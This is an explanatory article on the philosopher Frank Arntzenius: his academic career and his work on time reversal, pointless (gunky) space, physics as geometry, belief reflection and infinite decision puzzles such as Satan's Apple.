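# Frank Arntzenius: his career and his work on physics, probability and decision theory

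## Who is Frank Arntzenius, and where has he worked?

Frank Arntzenius is a philosopher of physics and decision theorist who taught for almost thirty years at American and British universities, the last ten at University College, Oxford. He started out as a physics student, and his early papers deal with quantum mechanics, causation and the direction of time. He later worked on how rational people should change their beliefs when they learn or forget something, and how they should choose when the choice is itself evidence. He retired in 2017.

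### From Groningen to Oxford

On his Oxford page, *Frank Arntzenius*, Arntzenius lists a *kandidaats* in physics (1975–79), roughly a bachelor's degree, from the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. In 1978 he also began an *inhaalprogramma* in philosophy there, a catch-up course that brought him to bachelor's level in two years. He earned a master's degree with distinction in philosophy, logic and scientific method from the London School of Economics (LSE) in 1981. He then left academic life and worked for two years in London for Friends of the Earth, the environmental group.

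He returned to the LSE in 1983 for a doctorate in the philosophy of science, funded by a Suntory-Toyota Scholarship for the first two years and a Lakatos Fellowship for the third. The three topics in the title of his 1987 dissertation, "Determinism, Time Reversibility and Measurement", broadly describe his work over the following decade. Determinism is the claim that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time. Laws are time-reversible if, whenever they permit a process, they also permit the same process run backwards. Measurement is a problem for both ideas because, in textbook quantum mechanics, a system evolves smoothly and deterministically until someone measures it, and then jumps at random into one of several states.

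Arntzenius went to the University of Pittsburgh's Department of History and Philosophy of Science in 1987 on a Mellon Postdoctoral Fellowship, and was a visiting lecturer at Harvard the following year. In 1989 he joined the University of Southern California as an assistant professor, and he became an associate professor there in 1993. He moved to Rutgers University in New Jersey as an associate professor in 1998 and was promoted to full professor in 2005.

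Arntzenius published roughly half of the 36 papers listed on his Oxford page during his nine years at Rutgers. The list stops at about 2008. The Rutgers papers include the ones on belief and memory that people outside the philosophy of physics are most likely to have read. Two colleagues in the department, the philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin and the metaphysician John Hawthorne, became his co-authors, as did a doctoral student, Hilary Greaves. Greaves finished her Rutgers thesis, "Spacetime Symmetries and the CPT Theorem", under his supervision in 2008, according to Wikipedia's *Hilary Greaves*, and later directed the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, a research centre linked to the effective altruism movement.

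Arntzenius went to Oxford in 2007 as professor of philosophy and Sir Peter Strawson Fellow at University College. The fellowship is named after the philosopher, who taught at the college after the Second World War. Arntzenius's own page still gives the post as "2007 - present", but in the *University College Record* (2017) the Master of the college, Sir Ivor Crewe, reported that he had retired at the end of the 2016–17 academic year "to devote himself, characteristically, to the voluntary sector". Arntzenius had earlier put his studies aside for Friends of the Earth. Crewe also called him a "dedicated and stimulating tutor".

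The college at first listed him as a Special Supernumerary Fellow for 2017–18, but the *University College Record* for 2018 does not include him in the governing body. The same issue announced the election of Joel David Hamkins, a set theorist from the City University of New York, as the new Strawson Fellow. Hamkins stayed until January 2022, according to the *Record* for that year, and Beau Madison Mount has held the fellowship since 2023, according to *Beau Madison Mount*, from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Arntzenius's emeritus status comes from the faculty and apparently not from the college. The faculty's 2026 listing, *University College*, includes him as emeritus faculty, but the college did not list him among its emeritus fellows in 2018.

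### What he wrote, and when

His first twelve papers, from 1990 to 1995, carry his name alone, and most of them are about physics. Several concern a principle of Hans Reichenbach, the German philosopher of science. Suppose two kinds of event go together more often than chance would allow, and neither causes the other. Reichenbach's principle is that some earlier event then causes both, and that the correlation disappears once one takes this common cause into account. A falling barometer and a storm are the stock example. The drop in air pressure causes both, and someone who already knows the pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. In symbols, if $C$ is the common cause of $A$ and $B$, then

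$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid C) = P(A \mid C) \times P(B \mid C),$$

where the upright bar means "given".

In quantum mechanics, pairs of particles show correlations even when experimenters measure them far apart. The physicist John Bell proved in 1964 that no common cause of this kind can explain these correlations if the cause is independent of what the experimenters choose to measure and no influence passes between the two sides. Studying common causes therefore soon leads to quantum theory and relativity, and Arntzenius wrote about both. He published "Common Causes and Physics" and "Causal Paradoxes in Special Relativity" in 1990, "The Common Cause Principle" in 1993, and "Space-like Connections" and "Relativistic Hidden Variable Theories?" in 1994. In 1999 he wrote the entry on Reichenbach's principle for the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, the standard online reference work in the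 field. Philosophie.ch's bibliography, *Frank Arntzenius*, also lists versions of the entry from 2005 and 2010.

A second early interest was the direction of time. The basic laws of physics work almost the same way in both directions of time, so it is not obvious why eggs break but do not unbreak, or whether time itself has a direction. "Electromagnetic Arrows of Time" (1993), "Indeterminism and the Direction of Time" (1995) and "Mirrors and the Direction of Time" (1997) are about these questions. He also wrote two papers, in 1990 and 1998, on modal interpretations of quantum mechanics, which try to give a system definite properties without the random jump at measurement. The title of the second, "Curiouser and Curiouser", suggests that he found these interpretations increasingly strange.

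In 1997 he published his first joint papers, both with the moral philosopher David McCarthy, and began to write on a new subject. One of the two, along with two later papers with Jeff Barrett, deals with decisions that involve either options with infinitely many possible outcomes or infinitely many choices in a row. In such cases, the averages that ordinary decision theory relies on may not exist.

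He then turned to belief. "Reflections on Sleeping Beauty", about a much-discussed puzzle in which a woman wakes without knowing what day it is, appeared in 2002. "Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection" followed in 2003, "Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" in 2004 and "Rationality and Self-Confidence" in 2007. Bayesianism is the view that rational belief comes in degrees that obey the laws of probability. In "No Regrets" (2008), he moved on to choice and gave a theory of how to decide when leaning towards one act gives a person reason to think another act better.

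Arntzenius continued to work on physics during these years. He asked whether an object really has a velocity at a single instant, or only over a stretch of time ("Are There Really Instantaneous Velocities?", 2000), and whether physics needs a space made of points ("Is Quantum Mechanics Pointless?"). In 2004 he returned to time reversal. A biographical note to his 2011 handbook chapter, *The CPT Theorem*, describes his research up to then as mostly philosophy of physics and decision theory. The theorem, which was also the subject of Greaves's thesis, belongs to quantum field theory. Roughly, it guarantees that the laws stay the same if one exchanges particles for antiparticles, left for right and past for future, all at once.

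By the time that chapter came out, he had finished a book, *Space, Time, and Stuff* (2012), which brings together his views on the structure of the physical world. His last major paper, "Utilitarianism, Decision Theory and Eternity" (2014), extends his interest in infinity to ethics. It discusses how someone who wants to maximise total welfare should choose if the universe may contain an infinite amount of it. The only later item Philosophie.ch lists is a 2023 version of the encyclopedia entry on time travel he first wrote with Maudlin, which adds the philosopher of physics Christopher Smeenk as a third author.

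About a third of what he published after 1996 is joint work. His main co-authors, each with one of the pieces they wrote together, are these:

| Co-author | Joint work | Year |
|---|---|---|
| David McCarthy | "The Two Envelope Paradox and Infinite Expectations" | 1997 |
| Jeff Barrett | "An Infinite Decision Puzzle" | 1999 |
| Tim Maudlin | "Time Travel and Modern Physics" | 2000 |
| Ned Hall | "On What We Know About Chance" | 2003 |
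| Adam Elga and John Hawthorne | "Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" | 2004 |
| John Hawthorne | "Gunk and Continuous Variation" | 2005 |
| Hilary Greaves | "Time Reversal in Classical Electromagnetism" | 2009 |
| Cian Dorr | "Calculus as Geometry", a chapter of *Space, Time, and Stuff* | 2012 |

### Credence, utility and choice

The papers on belief and choice assume a small stock of technical notions, none of them difficult.

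A person's credence in a claim is how strongly she believes it, measured from 0 if she is certain it is false to 1 if she is certain it is true. Credences are supposed to obey the laws of probability, so someone with credence 0.3 that it will freeze tonight should have credence 0.7 that it will not. The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how good the outcome is for the person choosing. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful.

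The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(\text{act}) = \sum_i P(\text{state}_i) \times U(\text{act in state}_i).$$

A gardener has to decide whether to cover her seedlings for the night. Her credence in frost is 0.3. If she leaves them uncovered, the outcome has utility 10 if there is no frost and 0 if there is, because frost would kill them all. Covering them saves them in any weather but means spending an hour in the cold, so the outcome has utility 8 either way. Leaving them uncovered has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and covering them has 8, so she should cover them even though frost is less likely than not. Leaving them uncovered would be better only if her credence in frost were below 0.2.

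Now let her look out of the window and see a clear sky. Clear nights are colder, so her credence in frost ought to go up, and conditionalization is the rule that fixes by how much. On learning $E$ and nothing more, her new credence in $X$ should be her old credence in $X$ given $E$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(X) = P_{\text{old}}(X \mid E) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(X \text{ and } E)}{P_{\text{old}}(E)}.$$

If her credence in a clear sky was 0.4 before she looked, and her credence in a clear sky together with frost was 0.24, then her new credence in frost is 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6. In effect, she rules out every possibility with clouds and scales up the rest proportionally so that they add up to 1 again. Leaving the seedlings uncovered now has an expected utility of only 4.

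The gardener's decision neither affects the weather nor provides evidence about it, so she can use the same credence in frost whichever act she is considering. But some acts are evidence about a state of the world that they do nothing to bring about, and philosophers disagree about which probabilities belong in the sum in those cases. Evidential decision theorists hold that one should choose the act that is the best news, judged by probabilities conditional on the act, while causal decision theorists hold that one should choose the act that one expects to cause the best results.

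## What does he think the physical world is made of?

Arntzenius thinks that the physical world is fundamentally geometry. In his view, the basic facts are about how the parts of various spaces are arranged, and ordinary spacetime is only one of those spaces. He bases this view on the principle that we should believe in the structure that makes the fundamental laws simple, and in no more than that. He has used this principle to argue against a built-in direction of time in electromagnetism and for the existence of unobservable spaces.

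### Running the world backwards

Newton's laws are time-reversible. If a film of a planet orbiting the sun is played backwards, the planet orbits the other way, which the laws also allow. If a law failed this test, that would be some evidence that time itself has a direction, because the law would hold only when time is counted in one direction.

Playing a film backwards reverses the order of the states, but it also changes some of the states. A ball moving left at three metres per second becomes a ball moving right at that speed. Nobody disputes this for velocity. The dispute is about magnetism. A particle with charge $q$ and velocity $\mathbf{v}$ in an electric field $\mathbf{E}$ and a magnetic field $\mathbf{B}$ feels the force

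$$\mathbf{F} = q(\mathbf{E} + \mathbf{v} \times \mathbf{B}).$$

When only a uniform magnetic field is present, the particle can move in a circle, and the sign of its charge determines the direction. In the reversed film it circles the opposite way, which violates the law unless the magnetic field is reversed too. Physics textbooks therefore reverse the magnetic field and leave the electric field unchanged. Then all the laws of classical electromagnetism hold in both directions of time.

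The philosopher David Albert objected in *Time and Chance* (2000) that the textbooks argue backwards, assuming the symmetry and then choosing the operation that delivers it. On his view, time reversal means the same things happening in the opposite order. Velocity flips because it is the rate of change of position. The magnetic field is not the rate of change of anything, so it should stay as it is, and then electromagnetism is not reversible. Malament (2003), in *On the Time Reversal Invariance of Classical Electromagnetic Theory*, replied that flipping the magnetic field makes good geometrical sense.

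Arntzenius and Greaves (2007), in *Time reversal in classical electromagnetism*, accept Albert's method but disagree with his result. They use a toy theory to illustrate that the textbook strategy can make almost any theory symmetric if one may choose the time reversal operation freely. In the toy theory, a particle's position $r$ always shrinks: $dr/dt = -kr$. This is plainly a one-way law. But the theory comes out symmetric if "time reversal" may also replace $r$ with $1/r$, because the shrinking solution played backwards grows like $e^{kt}$, and one over that quantity shrinks at the original rate.

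Arntzenius and Greaves's own rule for time reversal, which they find implicit in Malament's work, is to hold every fundamental quantity fixed and change only which direction of time counts as the future. Only quantities whose definitions depend on that choice then flip, so one has to know which quantities are fundamental before one can say what time reversal does. They call the question of the correct operation "a bit of a red herring" and want to know instead what spacetime and its contents are like.

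In relativity, the electric and magnetic fields are two aspects of a single object, the Maxwell–Faraday tensor, which observers in relative motion divide up differently. A particle's history is a path through spacetime, its worldline, and its four-velocity is an arrow of fixed length pointing along that path. The paper compares four accounts of what is really there:

| Account | What is fundamental | Electric field | Magnetic field | Reversible? |
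|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert | Separate electric and magnetic fields in Newtonian space and time | Stays | Stays | No |
| Malament | Worldlines without arrows, and a field that assigns a force to each line and charge | Stays | Flips | Yes |
| "Feynman" | Worldlines with built-in arrows, and the tensor itself | Flips | Stays | Yes |
| Structuralist | Worldlines without arrows, and charge ratios between particles | A matter of convention | A matter of convention | Yes |

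They admit that they know Albert's Newtonian view only from conversation and that it is consistent, but they use Ockham's razor against it. His account needs a standard of absolute rest, a preferred way of slicing spacetime into moments and an objective direction of time, while the relativistic accounts explain the same observations without any of these.

The "Feynman" account takes its name from Richard Feynman's remark that a positron, the antiparticle of the electron, is an electron moving backwards in time. Feynman did not mean that effects come before their causes. The idea rests on the relativistic force law, in which the force depends on the charge multiplied by the four-velocity, so changing the sign of both leaves the particle's motion unchanged. A positive particle whose worldline has an arrow pointing to the future therefore moves exactly like a negative one whose arrow points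 to the past. Electrons and positrons could then be a single kind of particle with a single charge, differing in which way their arrows point. This account needs one fewer kind of particle, but it has to put an arrow on every worldline.

If a particle travels from Harry to Mary, its time reverse on this account also travels from Harry to Mary, because the arrow is fundamental and time reversal doesn't change it. In *Two Approaches to Time Reversal*, seminar notes with insertions by Arntzenius, Norton (2009) recalls that he at first found this "quite untenable". After exchanging emails with both authors, he felt he understood fairly well why they think it admissible.

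The idea that reversing time turns particles into antiparticles is attractive because of the CPT theorem, in which C, for charge, swaps particles and antiparticles, P swaps left and right, and T swaps past and future. Charge is an odd thing to find in a theorem about the symmetries of space and time. But if reversing time already turns particles into antiparticles, then what physicists call CPT is really just PT, which involves only space and time. Arntzenius and Greaves offer this as a lead for future work and have not derived the theorem from it.

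Neutral particles are a serious problem for the account. The physics doesn't determine which way a neutral particle's arrow points, so one must either believe in a fact that makes no difference or give arrows only to charged particles, which the paper calls "an ugly hybrid". The structuralist account has a worse problem, because it defines the field by the forces on actual particles. If a universe had no particles, there would be no difference between one field and another, and a universe full of light would be the same as an empty one. The paper doesn't choose between the three relativistic accounts, and its authors suspect that classical electromagnetism cannot determine which is right.

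### Space without points

Standard physics treats space as made of points, each with no size. Points cause problems that don't depend on any particular theory. Suppose two solid blocks touch. If the point between them belongs to neither block, there is a gap. If it belongs to both, they overlap, and if it belongs to just one, something must explain why that one. Points also allow the Banach–Tarski construction, which divides a ball into finitely many pieces and reassembles them into two balls of the original size.

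In *Is quantum mechanics pointless?* (2003), Arntzenius asked whether quantum theory gives a further reason to do without points, and it seems to. The theory describes a particle by a wave function $\psi$, and the probability of finding the particle in a region is the integral of $|\psi|^2$ over that region. Changing $\psi$ at a single point changes no integral, so physicists count the original and altered functions as the same state. As Russell (2009) puts the argument in *The Structure of Gunk*, point-sized differences make no difference in the theory, so perhaps points never belonged in it.

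The alternative is gunk, David Lewis's word for stuff in which every part has smaller parts. Alfred North Whitehead and Alfred Tarski worked on such spaces in the twentieth century. Tarski's version can be modelled by taking ordinary space and ignoring boundaries, so that an interval with its end points and the same interval without them count as one region. This solves the problem of the touching blocks, but Russell uses a construction from Arntzenius to show that regions then can't be given sensible sizes.

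Take a line one inch long and mark off the middle quarter of an inch. Two pieces remain, one on each side. Mark off a sixteenth of an inch in the middle of each, then a sixty-fourth in the middle of each of the four pieces that remain, and so on for ever. The marked intervals have a total length of

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{2}{16} + \frac{4}{64} + \dots = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{16} + \dots = \frac{1}{2} \text{ inch}.$$

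The unmarked pieces get shorter without limit, so every stretch of the line, however short, overlaps some marked interval. In Tarski's kind of space every region contains a solid stretch, so every region of the line overlaps a marked interval too. Together the marked intervals therefore make up the whole inch, even though their lengths add up to only half an inch.

Peter Forrest independently found a similar argument that uses fractions. One can list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and put an interval of length 1/20 around the first, 1/40 around the second, 1/80 around the third and so on. The lengths add up to only 1/10. But every stretch of the line contains a fraction, so if boundaries do not count, these intervals together make up the whole line between 0 and 1.

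In *Gunk, Topology and Measure*, Arntzenius (2004) prefers a remedy that ignores differences of size zero instead of differences at the boundary. Points disappear, and so do lines and surfaces in three-dimensional space, because they have no volume. The part outside the marked intervals has a length of half an inch, so it stays, and the lengths add up again. Quantum mechanics ignores the same kind of difference between wave functions.

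The drawback is that left-over region, which Russell calls the Cantor Dust. It is half an inch long but contains no interval, and each of its parts divides into further parts that do not touch. It resembles a cloud of points, although this space has no points. People who gave up points because they wanted space to consist of solid chunks will not like it. Some of them adopted gunk to get rid of boundaries, and the Dust is a boundary of the intervals around it.

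Russell turned the size argument into a general theorem and found two ways out worth taking seriously. One is Arntzenius's, which gives up the claim that every region has a solid interior. The other allows a whole to be larger than the total size of an infinite list of parts that make it up. Forrest does this in a roundabout way. On his view, the marked intervals together form a region smaller than the inch, but there is no region for the difference. Someone could then paint every marked interval without having painted the inch, yet no unpainted part would be left. Russell himself suggests keeping the ordinary rules for parts and requiring sizes to add up only in finite cases. He argues that infinite processes often have surprising results. If someone paints the pages of an infinite stack one after another, infinitely many pages are blank at every step, but none are blank at the end.

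However, ordinary length does not even add up over finitely many of Tarski's regions, as Lando and Scott (2019) point out in *A Calculus of Regions Respecting Both Measure and Topology*. For example, one region can be made from the marked intervals of the odd-numbered steps and another from those of the even-numbered steps, with each region including its boundary. The Dust is part of both boundaries, so the first region measures 5/6 of an inch and the second 2/3, although they share only boundary and together make up one inch. Russell's route therefore needs some measure of size other than ordinary length. Lando and Scott look for a system of regions that respects both size and topology.

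In *A few points on gunky space* (2015), Dougherty attacks the quantum argument. Dougherty argues that Arntzenius considered the states of a quantum theory but left out its observables, the quantities one can measure. Once they are included, gunk appears to be incompatible with quantum mechanics. If so, Arntzenius loses his best physical argument for gunk, but the puzzle about touching blocks remains and his construction is still consistent. He had claimed only that space "may well" lack points.

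### Physics as geometry

*Space, Time, and Stuff* (2012) uses these ideas to argue that the fundamental structure of the physical world is purely geometrical. Its main claim is that spaces other than spacetime exist, and that one can use them to reduce all of physics to geometry. Baker (2014) reviewed the book for *Philosophy of Science*, and Carolyn Brighouse reviewed it for the *Journal of Philosophy* two years later.

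These spaces are fibre bundles, which attach a further space, the fibre, to each point of spacetime. Electromagnetism is the simplest case that physicists use. In quantum theory a charged particle has a phase, which works like the hand of a clock. The bundle attaches a circle, the clock face, to every point of spacetime. Hands at different points are on different faces, so comparing them requires a rule for carrying a hand along a path from one point to the other. This rule is the connection. A hand carried round a small closed loop may come back turned, and the amount of turning measures the electromagnetic field passing through the loop.

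Something similar happens if someone carries an arrow from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way round it and back to the Pole, always keeping the arrow as parallel to itself as the Earth's surface allows. The arrow returns at a right angle to its original direction because the surface is curved. The electromagnetic field is also curvature, but of a bundle of circles. The field is therefore the shape of a space bigger than spacetime, rather than a substance filling spacetime.

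Arntzenius uses his rule of method to argue that the circles exist and are not just mathematics. People believe in spacetime because the theories that include it are simpler than those that use only bodies and the distances between them. If the laws are also simpler with fibres, the same reasoning supports the fibres, and it would be arbitrary to believe only in the space we walk around in. Whether one accepts this structure as real also affects the argument about antiparticles. Arntzenius and Greaves note that if the connection is real, the tensor is fundamental, which leads more or less by default to the "Feynman" account.

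Weatherall (2014), in *Fiber Bundles, Yang-Mills Theory, and General Relativity*, complains that Arntzenius, like Tim Maudlin before him, draws philosophical conclusions from the bundle formalism while assuming that its physical significance is well understood. It is fair to ask Arntzenius to defend that assumption, but the complaint gives no reason to think the fibres are unreal.

Berghofer, François and Ravera (2025), in *What Price Fiber Bundle Substantivalism?*, challenge belief in the fibres more directly by extending the hole argument, a well-known difficulty for belief in the points of spacetime. In general relativity, one can take a solution of the equations and shuffle its contents among the points inside a small region, the hole, without changing anything outside it. This gives another solution that no observation can distinguish from the first. If the points are real things with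 identities of their own, the two solutions describe different worlds, and nothing outside the hole determines which is ours. The same problem arises for fibres, because one can turn the clock faces inside a region and adjust the connection to match.

This would be a bigger problem for Arntzenius if he believed only in fibres. But he already faces it for spacetime, where the usual reply is that points have no identity apart from their place in the whole structure, so the two solutions describe one world. He could say the same about fibres, but he would then have to be careful about what it means for a point on a fibre to exist.

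Another obstacle to the claim that physics is geometry is that physics is full of numbers. In *Calculus as Geometry*, the book's eighth chapter, Arntzenius and Dorr worry that a statement such as "the mass of this body in grams is 5" relates a body to a number, when the body's mass ought to be a fact about the physical world alone. They also worry that numbers may not exist. The project they call "easy" is to find purely physical relations that underlie the numerical ones, and the "hard" one is to state simple laws in terms of those relations without mentioning numbers, sets or functions.

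Many philosophers think the second worry is misplaced, because the success of physics supports belief in numbers just as it supports belief in electrons. Arntzenius and Dorr reply that physicists came to believe in electrons after comparing theories with and without them. Physicists have hardly ever tried to write a theory without numbers, so the success of their existing theories provides little evidence about whether numbers are needed.

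Arntzenius and Dorr model their account on Hartry Field's 1980 treatment of Newtonian gravity. Field describes spacetime with three relations among its points: two points are simultaneous, one point lies between two others, and two points are as far apart as another two. He also uses relations among points to describe the gravitational potential, which is the potential energy per unit mass at each point. Betweenness and equal difference are enough for the potential because it has no natural zero. Mass density does have a natural zero, since some places contain no mass, so Arntzenius and Dorr use a relation of summing for it instead.

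The hard part is calculus, because the law of gravity is about rates of change. Suppose the potential $\varphi$ changes steadily from point $p$ to $p'$, and also from $q$ to $q'$. It changes at the same rate along both lines if

$$\frac{\varphi(p') - \varphi(p)}{\varphi(q') - \varphi(q)} = \frac{|pp'|}{|qq'|}.$$

Both sides are ratios, so the choice of units for length and potential does not matter, and one can define the comparison using Field's relations, much as Euclid compared ratios. Where the potential does not change steadily, the two ratios must agree as closely as one likes for points close enough to $p$ and $q$. This is the ordinary definition of a derivative, stated without numbers. Newton might have approved of this approach, since he wrote that Descartes's algebraic geometry, put into words, would be "so tedious and entangled as to provoke nausea".

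For this to work, the world has to contain enough points. If there were only three instants of time, there would be very few facts about betweenness, and many different numerical scales would fit them. Even having an instant between any two others is not enough, because a time line with an instant for every fraction meets that condition but has a gap where the square root of 2 should be. Field closes such gaps with an axiom about regions of time as well as instants.

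Mass is more awkward because the world may contain only a few different masses, too few to fix a scale. Arntzenius and Dorr say that Field largely ignores this problem. The problem gives a further reason to believe in extra spaces. If there is a space of possible masses, like the space of possible locations, it can have all the points the axioms require, whether or not any body occupies them.

Field's method also relies on straight lines in a flat spacetime, but modern physics uses curved spaces. The chapter's main technical contribution is to extend the method to differentiable manifolds, the smooth and possibly curved spaces on which general relativity and fibre bundles depend. The project is in tension with gunk, however, because Field's relations hold between points. If space has no points, the geometry will have to be rewritten in terms of regions.

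## What did he show about belief, memory and infinity?

Arntzenius used cases involving memory or infinity to show that a rational person can know that her credence in something will fall, yet have no reason to lower it now. With Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, he also argued that someone who makes infinitely many choices can end in disaster without making a mistake. He later worked on how to act, and what to believe, if the universe contains infinitely many people.

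### The road to Shangri-La

Belief Reflection, which the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, is the principle that one's credence now should equal the credence one expects to have later. If several later credences are possible, the expected credence is their average, weighted by probability. The gardener who looked out of her window obeys the principle. Before looking, she knows that a clear sky, which has probability 0.4, would raise her credence in frost to 0.6, and that a cloudy one would lower it to 0.1. The average is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is her current credence.

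Arntzenius's best-known counterexample comes from "Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection" (2003). In it, a traveller may enter Shangri-La only if, once inside, she no longer knows which path she took. The guardians toss a fair coin to decide her path, sending her by the mountains if it lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. She keeps her memories if she comes by the mountains, but if she comes by the sea, the guardians replace her memory of the journey with a false memory of the mountains as she enters.

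Suppose the coin lands heads. On the road she sees the mountains and is certain of heads. Once inside she still remembers them, but she would have the same memory if the coin had landed tails, so her credence in heads should drop to 1/2. On the road she is certain of heads even though she knows this drop is coming, which violates Belief Reflection. The drop also violates conditionalization, because that rule only eliminates possibilities, and tails has become possible again. Her credence changes even though she has forgotten nothing, because she can no longer tell that her memory is genuine.

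Wolfgang Schwarz, in *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, uses the story to separate two views, one on which only present evidence counts and one on which past evidence counts too. On the second view, one could argue that the traveller should stay certain because she once saw the mountains. But she can no longer tell what her past evidence was. A traveller who had come by the sea would feel just as entitled to be certain that she had come by the mountains, and she would be wrong.

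The blog post *Person moments make sense of anthropics* defends conditionalization by treating a person's earlier credences as another source of information, which memory loss can cut off. Arntzenius later adopted a rule consistent with this view. In *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, Dorr and Arntzenius (2016) start from a person's priors, the credences she should have before any evidence, and conditionalize them on all the evidence she has at the moment. The traveller's prior for heads is 1/2, and her present evidence is equally likely whether the coin landed heads or tails, so her credence in heads should again be 1/2.

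The 2003 paper also discusses the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory of the first waking before the second. Arntzenius agrees with Elga that her credence in heads should be 1/3 whenever she wakes.

### Infinitely many good bets

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne describe someone who violates Belief Reflection even though his memory is perfectly safe and he always conditionalizes. God will pick one of infinitely many planets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the archangel Gabriel thinks each equally likely. Gabriel's credence that the number will be odd is 1/2. He sorts the planets into groups with one odd and two even numbers each: {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on. God will tell him which group the chosen planet is in. Gabriel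 knows beforehand that, whichever group it is, his credence in an odd number will fall to 1/3. If he used groups with one odd and four even numbers, it would fall to 1/5.

The authors admit that this is a drawback of letting people spread their credence evenly over infinitely many possibilities. One argument for forbidding it uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. For each planet $n$, Satan offers Gabriel a bet that loses $2 if God picks that planet and otherwise wins $1/2ⁿ. The chance of any one planet being picked is infinitesimal, so every bet looks good. But God must pick one of them, so Gabriel loses $2 on that bet and wins less than $1 in total on the others.

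Many philosophers take vulnerability to a Dutch book as a sign of irrationality. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that this is a mistake when the number of bets is infinite. One of their examples, which comes from the philosopher Vann McGee, needs only a fair coin. In St Petersburg a man called Ivan offers to toss the coin until it lands tails, and Bill may take as many of Ivan's bets as he likes. The first four are these, in dollars:

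| First tails on | Chance | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | All bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 1/2 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 2 | 1/4 | 0 | +9 | −10 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | +21 | −22 | −1 |
| Expected value | | +1.50 | +0.25 | +0.125 | +0.0625 | −1 |

The second bet, for instance, has an expected value of ½ × (−$4) + ¼ × $9 = $0.25. Later bets follow the same pattern, each with half the expected value of the one before. Every bet is favourable, and the expected values add up to $2. But whichever toss first lands tails, Bill wins one bet and loses $1 more than he won on the next. If the coin never lands tails, which has zero probability, he loses $1 on the first bet. So if he takes all the bets, he is certain to lose $1.

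If he takes only the first ten bets, he loses $1 when tails comes up within nine tosses, which has a chance of 511/512, and wins $3,069 when it first comes up on the tenth. His expected gain is just under $2, and all of it comes from that unlikely win on the last bet, which no further bet cancels. Each extra bet makes the win larger and less likely, but if he takes them all, he cannot win because there is no last bet.

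The standard remedy is to put an upper limit on utilities, so that the prizes cannot keep growing in value. Arntzenius and his co-authors prefer to avoid this. They imagine a Methuselah who would give up a sure dollar for any chance of extra life, however small, provided the extra life was long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but no utilities with an upper limit can represent them.

### Satan's Apple

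Arntzenius and his co-authors' own solution depends on an example that involves no chance. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take whichever she wants. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden. Otherwise there is no penalty. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns utilities to the pieces and to expulsion. The first piece is half the apple and has utility 1/2, the second is a quarter and has utility 1/4, and so on, while expulsion has utility −10. Taking nothing gives Eve 0, and taking everything gives her 1 − 10 = −9.

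Satan tells her to consider one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many other pieces, taking the first as well gives her more apple without penalty. If she takes infinitely many others, she will have to leave the Garden anyway and may as well have the extra apple. Taking the first piece is therefore her dominant option, better whatever else she does. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

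Suppose first that Eve has to decide about all the pieces at once. Then her options are whole sets of pieces, and taking every piece is plainly worse than taking none. Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that rationality requires one to take each dominant option when there are finitely many choices, but not when there are infinitely many. If someone has a finite wardrobe, and her green trousers look better than any others whatever she wears with them, she must choose an outfit with the green trousers, because some outfit is best and any outfit without them could be improved. But Eve has no best set. The first ten pieces give her 1023/1024, and eleven would give her slightly more. The only advice one can give her is to take a large finite number. Bill and Gabriel should likewise judge whole packages of bets, and they need not take every bet just because each one is good.

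In the other version, Satan offers the pieces one by one, faster and faster, so that Eve makes all her decisions within an hour. If she can bind herself, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. If she can't, what she should do depends on how she thinks each choice will affect the later ones. If she is confident that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should refuse. But this influence must be extremely reliable, because if she still had an independent chance of one in ten million of taking each later piece, she would be practically certain to take infinitely many.

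If Eve is sure that her present choice has no influence on her later ones, Satan's argument works at every step, and the authors accept that she is rationally required to take every piece. She could resolve to stop after a million, but the next piece would still be worth taking when it came. Their second thesis is that people who cannot bind themselves may be ruined without being irrational.

This is less strange than it sounds, because no single piece gets Eve expelled from the Garden. At any point she has taken only finitely many pieces, and whether she has to leave depends entirely on the pieces still to come. Anyone who calls her irrational must therefore fault her for the series as a whole. Arntzenius and his co-authors reject standards that judge a whole series of choices, because people only ever face one decision at a time. But the case depends heavily on the assumption that Eve cannot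 influence her later choices. Most people can make themselves at least somewhat more likely to do something by resolving to do it, and the authors agree that it can be irrational not to use this ability.

Two choices are enough to cause the same trouble if memory fails and utilities have no upper limit. In the paper's example, one lottery ticket is always worth twice as much as the other. If a player learns the value of either ticket, the other has a 3/7 chance of being worth double and a 4/7 chance of being worth half, except that a $1 ticket always goes with a $2 one. She learns that ticket A is worth $4, so ticket B is worth $4.57 on average, and she pays a cent to swap. The organisers then make her forget A's value and tell her that B is worth $8. A is now worth $9.14 on average, so she pays another cent to swap back. She could foresee both swaps, and binding herself not to swap would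 have saved her two cents.

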